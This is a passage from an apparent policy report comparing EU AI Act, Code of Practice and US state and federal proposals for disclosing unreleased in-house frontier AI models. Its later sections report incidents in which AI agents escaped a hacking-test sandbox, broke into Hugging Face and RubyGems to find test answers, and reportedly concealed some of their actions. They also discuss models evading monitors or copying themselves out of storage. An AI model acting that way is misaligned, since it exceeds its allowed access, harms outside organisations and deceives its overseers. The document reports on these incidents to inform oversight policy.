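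Several parts of the report concern models other than the one on sale. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used and expects to use the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, it must outline the techniques it intends to use over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones in capabilities and tendencies. Measure 7.5 requires it to report developments that change the overall risk, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

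The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and supply all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. An official who read such reports from every leading developer would have a fair idea of what models were coming. California, by contrast, does not prescribe what internal-use summaries must contain.

The Code's definition of a model also helps, because in risk assessments it generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards. If customers get a restricted version while staff use a stronger one, the report should cover both. But the company may regard the stronger version as a new model, which would need no report until its own release.

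The updating rule in Measure 7.6 has a similar weakness. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable public models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think that their justification no longer holds. But they can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed since the last report. Suppose a company leaves its public model unchanged for a year and works only on a successor that it keeps in-house. It could skip the routine updates, each of which would have included a new six-month outlook, while its hidden lead grew.

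The Code is broader than the state laws in two other respects. Signatories have to consider "concentration of power" when they identify risks, and the ability to automate AI research counts as a possible source of risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a developer using its lead to accumulate power, which signatories must at least consider.

Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of secure storage. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code applies these duties to the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development.

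### Who may read the documents

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They would probably remove their forecasts of future risk tiers, which would interest rivals. A model that never goes on sale has no Model Report, so the public gets no summary of one.

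Developers submit their documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform. Article 78 of the Act applies to what the office receives, and requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. It still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and allows the Commission to share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The Commission could therefore warn governments, and possibly the public, about a dangerous unreleased model more easily than California's emergency office can. But it has no duty to do so, and nothing in Article 78 gives a hospital or a rival developer a right to the documents.

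### When is a model on the market?

Most of these duties depend on a company placing its model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. This ordinarily means a sale or a release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around such terms. He says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model its developer is still testing.

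Pistillo sets out several ways the Act could still cover in-house use. They start from the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let it do useful work. Article 2(1) applies the Act to a company that puts a *system* into service, and the Act defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, such as a developer's Paris office, and systems that a foreign developer runs abroad if somebody uses their output in the EU.

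These provisions are clear enough for systems, but the notice and the Code concern models. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. One solution is to read that phrase broadly, so that a developer places a model on the market when it gives the model to its own EU staff. The Commission's guide to EU product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU law on deforestation expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity.

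The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models partly support this view. One of their examples of placing on the market is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Pistillo concedes that the broad reading strains the natural meaning of the words. It would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act defines separately.

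Pistillo finds a second argument more persuasive, based on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Under the recital, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to write software or run experiments, so nearly every useful in-house model is part of a system. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised in-house systems but not its most capable ones.

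Opponents can cite the same recital, which also exempts a developer's own model from these duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission would probably argue that "always" includes models used only internally, while a developer could argue that some obligations are not "relevant" to such models.

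Opponents have a stronger argument in Article 3(63), because it is part of the binding text. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Two other articles exempt research more directly.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, since a recital treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research under REACH includes scaling up production. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study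 it, but not a model that improves the training of the next product.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific but enormous, and a basic discovery about learning may end up in a company's next product.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when staff start using the system for their work. The lawyer Barry Scannell reads it more broadly. He told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

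### A model that only trains its successor

The two sides are easiest to compare on the case that worries people most. Suppose a company will never sell its research model, but uses thousands of copies of it to write code and run experiments for a successor that it plans to sell in Europe.

Supporters of coverage would argue that the research model needs tools to do this, so it is part of a system that the company has put into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. The exemption in Article 2(6) does not apply, because the research is aimed at a product. Article 2(8) exempted the development of the research model, but that exemption ended when the company began using the model. The internal process is also essential to a product, since the successor would not exist without it.

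The company would answer that Article 3(63) describes its model almost exactly, because it uses the model for research and development and has not placed it on the market. It would add that building a product is different from providing one, since it could switch off the research model and still serve every customer, and that the work affects nobody's rights. Because all of the work is development of the successor, which is not yet on the market, Article 2(8) arguably exempts it too.

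A court could decide the matter on location alone, without reaching these arguments. If the staff and servers are all in California, the company has not supplied the research model for use in the EU. Article 2(1) would still apply to the system if employees in Paris used its output, but the clause on output refers only to systems, so supporters would again need Recital 97 to extend it to the model.

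The company has the somewhat better argument in this pure case, because a court would have to let a recital override a definition in the binding text. But the pure case may be uncommon. A model that also screens job applicants in Paris affects people's rights, and one that keeps a customer service running is essential to that service. To stay outside the Act, a company would have to avoid using its most useful model in much of its own business.

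Even if the company wins, the AI Office should eventually learn something about the research model. When the successor goes on sale, its Model Report must describe how the company developed it, including the training method. By then, the research model will have finished the work that outsiders might have wanted to know about.

### The Commission's position

The Commission has avoided the most extreme answers. It told Soares that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code says the same about a model that the company will later release, but the Commission's answer does not settle whether the duties apply to a model that is never released.

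According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

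*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are outside the Act, and notes that a model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in that incident. But on the official's theory, such a model comes under the Act only after it has got out. The theory may help the Commission punish a careless company, but it gives no one early warning of what the company has.

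### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models even before release, and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and other press accounts). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

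The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in late July 2026, does not appear to have changed any of this. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese press report on the start of enforcement, lists later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems and new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. None of those changes concerns the Article 52 notice, the Code or confidentiality, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

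The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Soares lists the subjects as security against threats, independent outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The list does not include the capability of unreleased models.

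The office could probably ask about that too, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. A Model Report must outline how more advanced models may differ from current ones, so the office could presumably ask for the evidence behind that outline. A company that answered with incorrect or misleading information would risk a fine.

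Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and had then asked them for information. Bot Mutiny does not report any finding that either company broke the Act.

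The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, in which, as Soares recounts, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The acknowledgement is the clearest sign so far that the Commission expects to hear about at least some incidents that begin in testing. The missing report also shows how much the system depends on companies to report their own incidents. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

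The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports that the Office has since opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. These steps should make it a little less dependent on what companies choose to send.

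The Commission's most severe measure is poorly suited to unreleased models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Losing the European market for a public model would cost a company a great deal of money. But the developer of an unreleased model has no customers for it to lose, and could comply with a withdrawal order while continuing to use the model at its headquarters.

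Orders to reduce risk would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. Such an order would limit what a model can do inside the company, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applies to that model.

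## What further disclosure has been proposed or agreed outside these laws?

Outsiders would first want to know how much stronger a developer's in-house models are than its public ones. No American state law requires developers to disclose this, and the nearest European equivalent is the outlook on future models in a Model Report. Researchers have proposed regular reports that would include the comparison, and an advocacy group wants a federal requirement to report how far AI has taken over AI research. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but by September 2026 it had shown the terms to only a few companies.

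### A list of questions for developers

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues drew up a list of questions, because neither California's law nor the Code specifies what a developer should say about in-house use. The questions fall into four categories:

- capabilities: whether an in-house model is a variant of a public one, how it scores on a few public tests, what share of the company's internal computation runs on such models, and broadly how their abilities differ from those of public models;
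- usage: which tasks the models do, whether they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- safety mitigations: what monitoring and controls the company uses, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour;
- governance: which uses the company forbids, which behaviours it watches for, who has access, what rules staff must follow, and how the company updates all this.

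Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything, so they picked four questions they think offer a large benefit for little burden or risk. A company would say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its in-house models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, what safety mitigations it has, and what share of the changes to its training process human experts review, and how. They include the last question because an in-house model's mistakes or sabotage could pass unnoticed into its successor. If the reviewed share fell from 80% to 10% within a year, a regulator would know that human experts had largely stopped checking changes to how the company trains its models.

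They left out some questions as lower priorities, including how long each model has been in use. This omission matters for unreleased models, because a single date would show outsiders how many months ahead of the public the company's staff are.

### How far ahead is the in-house model?

The question about differing capabilities is the most relevant to the hidden frontier. Charnock and colleagues want a broad answer that would mention, for example, a sudden improvement in offensive hacking. They expect little difficulty, because two companies' policies may already call for the information. Under Anthropic's policy, its risk reports will cover in-house models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones. OpenAI's policy applies to any internal AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

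Even a one-sentence answer could be useful. A bank that had used the best public model to look for flaws and found none could keep looking, or at least keep its engineers on call, if it knew that the developer had a stronger model.

But a broad answer also lets the company choose its words. One company might report "improved cybersecurity skills" and another, with the same results, a dramatic jump. Test scores would be easier to compare, and Charnock and colleagues suggest two tests, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for long programming tasks. They concede that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both. If a public model scores 94% and an in-house model 97%, the reported gap is three points, although the in-house model fails half as often. Even a far better model could score at most three points higher, because the maximum is 100%.

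A model's capability also depends on how much computation it gets for each problem. A company could let customers run a model for a minute and let its own researchers run the same model for a day. The two groups would have very different tools, but a comparison of models would show no difference. Asking what share of computation a company uses internally helps a little, since a company that moves computing power to in-house models can get more out of them. A fuller disclosure would include the in-house model's results at the amount of computation staff actually use.

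A company that has fallen behind its rivals could report a large gap between its in-house and public models even if the in-house model only matches one a competitor already sells. An official with reports from every leading developer could account for this, but someone who read only one company's summary would struggle to.

Some unreleased models might not be covered. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one whose work materially shapes the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. They include models that are also on sale, because they think an agent with access to the training process needs supervision whether or not customers can use it too. They treat models that only the developer can use as a related but separate problem, and expect nearly all of them to meet the definition anyway. That is probably right for most, but if OpenAI had used its unreleased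 mathematics model only to prove theorems, the model would not have met the definition, however advanced it was.

### When to report, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of in-house models changes significantly. The early reports could reveal a short-lived gap like Astra's, which quarterly reports might miss. But they rely on the company to notice the change and judge it significant.

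A 2026 report by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discussed by Charnock and colleagues, proposes a way to make that judgement less arbitrary. A company would first publish a safety case, a structured argument that its in-house use is safe, and would report again whenever something invalidated the argument. For example, if the argument relied on a model being unable to evade its monitors, the company would have to report again if the model evaded them in a test. The length of each report would depend on how much capability or risk had grown, so in a quarter when neither had grown much, the company could mostly reaffirm its last report. Charnock and colleagues would also have companies report new uses in AI development even when the old argument still covers them. They worry that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

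They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in the documents that companies publish with each new model. A report tied to releases would miss research that leads to no particular product, and it would stop if a company stopped releasing models.

Each report would have two versions. The public would get a general summary, redacted where even a summary would reveal too much. Trusted evaluators and regulators, such as California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office, would get the details in confidence. Companies would decide what goes into each version until people better understand the risks of disclosure, such as helping competitors. This concedes a lot to companies, because a company could answer the question about differing capabilities only in the confidential version, which the bank would not see.

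The proposal has no legal force, but regulators could use it as a template. New York's law offers the clearest route because it lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements. California's office could ask developers to follow the list in their internal-use summaries, but developers could refuse.

### Notice before staff use a model

Under the plan by Stix and colleagues, a company would write a system card and share it with selected officials before using a model internally. A government could then learn of a powerful research model earlier, before the model had spent three months improving its successor. The plan draws on how other industries handle biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides.

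It is hard to say when in-house use begins. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, points out that in-house systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment. It is unclear, for example, which of the Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots that Anthropic's staff used would have needed a card. A company could write a card for the first snapshot and update it when test results crossed a preset limit, which would make the plan similar to reporting on significant change.

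Kwon and Casper also recommend regular reports and incident reports. Acharya and Delaney recommend both in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025) and, like Stix and colleagues, add outside evaluations or oversight bodies. Acharya and Delaney are especially concerned about theft and sabotage of in-house models, and about models that exploit their access to a company's training systems. To address this last danger, a regulator needs to know which systems a model can access as well as how capable it is.

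In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan and colleagues consider how far AI is replacing people in AI research. Relevant signs include shifts of computing power and staff towards internal use, the extent of human oversight, and incidents such as a model trying to copy itself out of the company. Comparing capabilities shows how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones today, while these measures give some idea of whether that lead is about to grow. If two companies have equal leads but one has just handed most of its experiments to AI agents, that company's lead deserves closer attention.

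### A federal duty to report automated research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint issued in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make such measurements compulsory. It would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It counts in-house use as deployment, as New York's first text did.

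The reporting rules follow American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and promptly announce major events. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. If AI agents working on their own used 20% of a company's research computing in March and 50% by the end of April, the government would learn of the increase in early May rather than in the summer, with the next quarterly report.

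An auditor could check most of the figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories. Companies could add estimates of how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. This is sensible, because a company has records of its computing use but can only guess at what its staff would have done without AI.

Developers would also report what share of the AI's output people examine, and whether that amounts to meaningful oversight. Oversight would count as meaningful only if, among other conditions, people can step in before the output enters the company's wider research and have enough time and information to assess it. For example, if 10,000 agents each propose one change an hour and 50 employees review them, each employee has 18 seconds per change. The company could truthfully say that a human approves every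 change, but its reviews would surely not count as meaningful oversight.

Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses these reports on AI research because progress in it speeds up every other danger, and because human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows. The group also notes that the best evidence on whether AI research will accelerate itself is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private. The filings would be confidential, but there would be public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a public annual report combining the companies' data. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

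These filings would reveal only part of what unreleased models can do. If a model became far better at hacking but the amount of research the company had automated stayed the same, no material-change filing would be due. Other parts of the blueprint address this by requiring each developer's safety framework to say when the developer would notify federal authorities about hacking, weapons and other risks, and by having government examiners test models themselves. In an emergency, officials could also halt development or in-house use for 72 hours, and would have to ask a court for longer. The government could therefore act on a filing, which California's law does not provide for with its summaries.

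Figures from several companies are useful only if the companies count the same way. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI has a direct interest in the matter, since the document also lists an automated AI researcher among its goals.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026).

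### Bills in Congress

In September 2024, before California passed its law, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report to the federal government on their development of frontier models and on large computing clusters, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Companies would also have reported their cybersecurity measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities. Because the proposal covered development, a company could not have avoided reporting by keeping a model in-house.

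The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, to decide what developers must file with it and what they must publish, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The information would include summaries of training data, how the developer trains the model, and whether it collects users' data. FedScoop describes a bill of the same name that seeks documentation before a model's commercial deployment and exempts fully open-source models. These disclosures would help a hospital choosing a model to buy, but would reveal little about models that are not for sale.

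The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, comes closer to the state laws. It would require developers of frontier models to disclose information about them and undergo a form of third-party audit, and would bar retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of it as a bill, which covers independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

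How much such a bill would reveal about unreleased frontier models depends largely on when the reports are due. California's transparency report is due at release, so if Congress copied it, a developer would never have to file one for a model it kept in-house. Audits could reveal more if auditors were allowed to examine models that only the developer's staff use.

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that two Democratic and two Republican senators were introducing a transparency bill for certain AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. The separate Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models also includes a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. That duty could in principle cover harm from a model that is still in-house, but a company can take care without disclosing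 what models it has.

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, complained that lawmakers and the public know very little about the abilities of AI companies' models. They called for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They welcomed recent voluntary commitments to transparency but thought them no substitute for binding rules, and they asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

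Any federal disclosure duty would also need an office able to understand the reports. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. New York's office, by comparison, made its first full-time hire in September.

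### The White House's unpublished framework

The federal government already reviews some models before the public gets them. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for these reviews. The administration finished the framework by its internal deadline of 1 August, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The White House previewed it in August to a select group of technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. By 9 September few others had seen it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for disclosure of both the framework and the legal authority behind it.

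Only a few of the framework's terms are known: companies take part voluntarily, it covers certain powerful models, and the government gets access before wider release. Taking part may be less voluntary than it sounds, however. In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this critic's description is accurate, companies have a strong incentive to cooperate with a process whose rules most of them cannot read.

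More than two dozen organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some passages for national security or confidentiality, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress also needed this information because it was writing its own rules for the same models. In an earlier statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

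The letter also argued that secrecy favours the largest companies. Stan (2026) took up this point the same day in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that knows what reviewers will look for can run the same tests during training and plan its release around the review. A smaller developer may discover a requirement only when its model is finished, and then lose months. This advantage for the largest companies would also weaken a balance of power, which needs several developers near the frontier.

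A defender of secrecy could argue that companies will train their models to pass any test they know about. That is a good reason to keep individual test questions secret, but a poor reason to hide the general rules from the public after letting the developers of the most powerful models review them.

The framework has mixed effects on the hidden frontier. Government reviewers see a model before its public release, so someone outside the company knows what it can do. But a company that never plans a public release would have no obvious occasion to submit its model. A review that delays a release also lengthens the time when only the company and the government have the model. During that time, the company's staff can keep using the model to build its successor, unless the company is required to stop using it.

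In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. The task force will reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Infrastructure operators are among those who most need warning of a stronger unreleased model, but this outreach gives them no right to be warned.

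The table compares the White House framework with the more detailed proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days, or sooner on significant change | Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of in-house models | Public summary; details to regulators and trusted evaluators | None; regulators could use it as a template |
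| Stix and colleagues | Before in-house use begins | Capabilities, test results and safety measures | Cleared staff and relevant government agencies | None; recommendation to companies |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August blueprint | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change | Automation of AI research and human oversight of it | Federal government; limited public summaries | Binding if Congress enacts it |
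| Commerce Department, 2024 | Development of frontier models and computing clusters | Development activities, cybersecurity and red-teaming results | Federal government | Proposed as a mandatory rule |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Before commercial deployment, with continuing duties | Training data, training methods and collection of users' data | Federal Trade Commission and the public | Binding if Congress enacts it |
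| White House framework | Before public release | Access to certain powerful models for review | Federal government | Voluntary, under an executive order |

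## What have disclosures revealed so far, and can outsiders check them?

The public has so far learned very little about unreleased models from the new laws. In 2026 outsiders learned much more from a hacked company, reporters, a stock-market filing and what developers chose to publish. Outsiders have checked some of these disclosures, but usually with the developer's permission and within limits it set.

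### California's first year

A large frontier developer on California's default schedule should have sent the Office of Emergency Services at least three internal-use summaries by early December 2026. The public cannot tell whether any developer did, because the summaries are confidential and the office does not have to mention them in its yearly reports.

Legislators seem to know little more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which examined the bill in 2025, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If she cannot tell whether developers comply, a hospital or a rival developer has little chance of finding out.

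The first prominent allegation of a breach concerned a public model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman described as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

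OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

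The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own engineers, it would not have had to publish the report. Outsiders might then never have learned that the model had reached the high-risk level, and a watchdog would have found the same breach much harder to spot.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of OpenAI over a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, and in November he sued OpenAI over its safety practices. The lawsuit may reveal more than any summary, because the state can demand documents and question employees under oath.

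In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

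Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but name gaps, mostly in verification. They say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat some basic questions as undecided, such as how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office understand what it receives, and another has joined Anthropic.

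### What developers chose to publish

Anthropic has published some unusually specific figures about in-house use. A graph in its *When AI builds itself* shows how much code its staff produce, and separately marks when they got Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released. Outsiders can therefore see that the company used the model privately before release, and roughly when that use began.

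The company also reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, then under the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, the researcher's total output grows with the square root of code output. Eight times as much code would therefore mean about 2.8 times as much total output. Under every economic model METR tried, coding agents alone more than doubled research output per person.

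METR's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If the amount of useful code had only tripled, the same formula would give a factor of about 1.7. Even so, outsiders could use one published number to make their own estimate and argue about it.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models, including those it uses in-house. In its August 2026 report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. The company also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. SB 53 requires a public report of this kind only if the company's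 own framework promises one.

OpenAI gave a more direct warning in August about an unreleased model, Astra. It said Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work with Astra until security was stronger (Fortune, 25 August 2026). No state law required this warning. Defenders learned of a specific danger before the model's public release, but only by a few weeks.

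### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Andrš notes that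 OpenAI's report on the incident gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model that the company used only internally.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose any of this in the United States. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the incident with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED described the law as expressly excluding evaluations like it. The definition also requires that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena found harder to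 argue when the damage was limited.

California's officials agreed that the duty did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The most detailed outside evidence came later that month from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Mission Local, they reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had tried to conceal some of what they did. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that public accounts did not show whether the agents had hidden anything.

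The new evidence strengthens the case that the models deceived their developer, but it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. A developer has to judge both questions within 15 days of discovering an incident, when it may be the only party with the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so a legislature should not make the duty to report depend on the developer already having it.

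The voluntary investigation was also limited. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report covers the agents in much more detail than the company.

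Outside experts had asked about both. Within three days of OpenAI's first statement, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had posted 13 points for OpenAI to explain, and a security firm had listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Fortune (2026). A mandatory report would have answered few of these questions, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short description. Outsiders have learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than they would have from full compliance with SB 53.

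### Incidents that took months to surface

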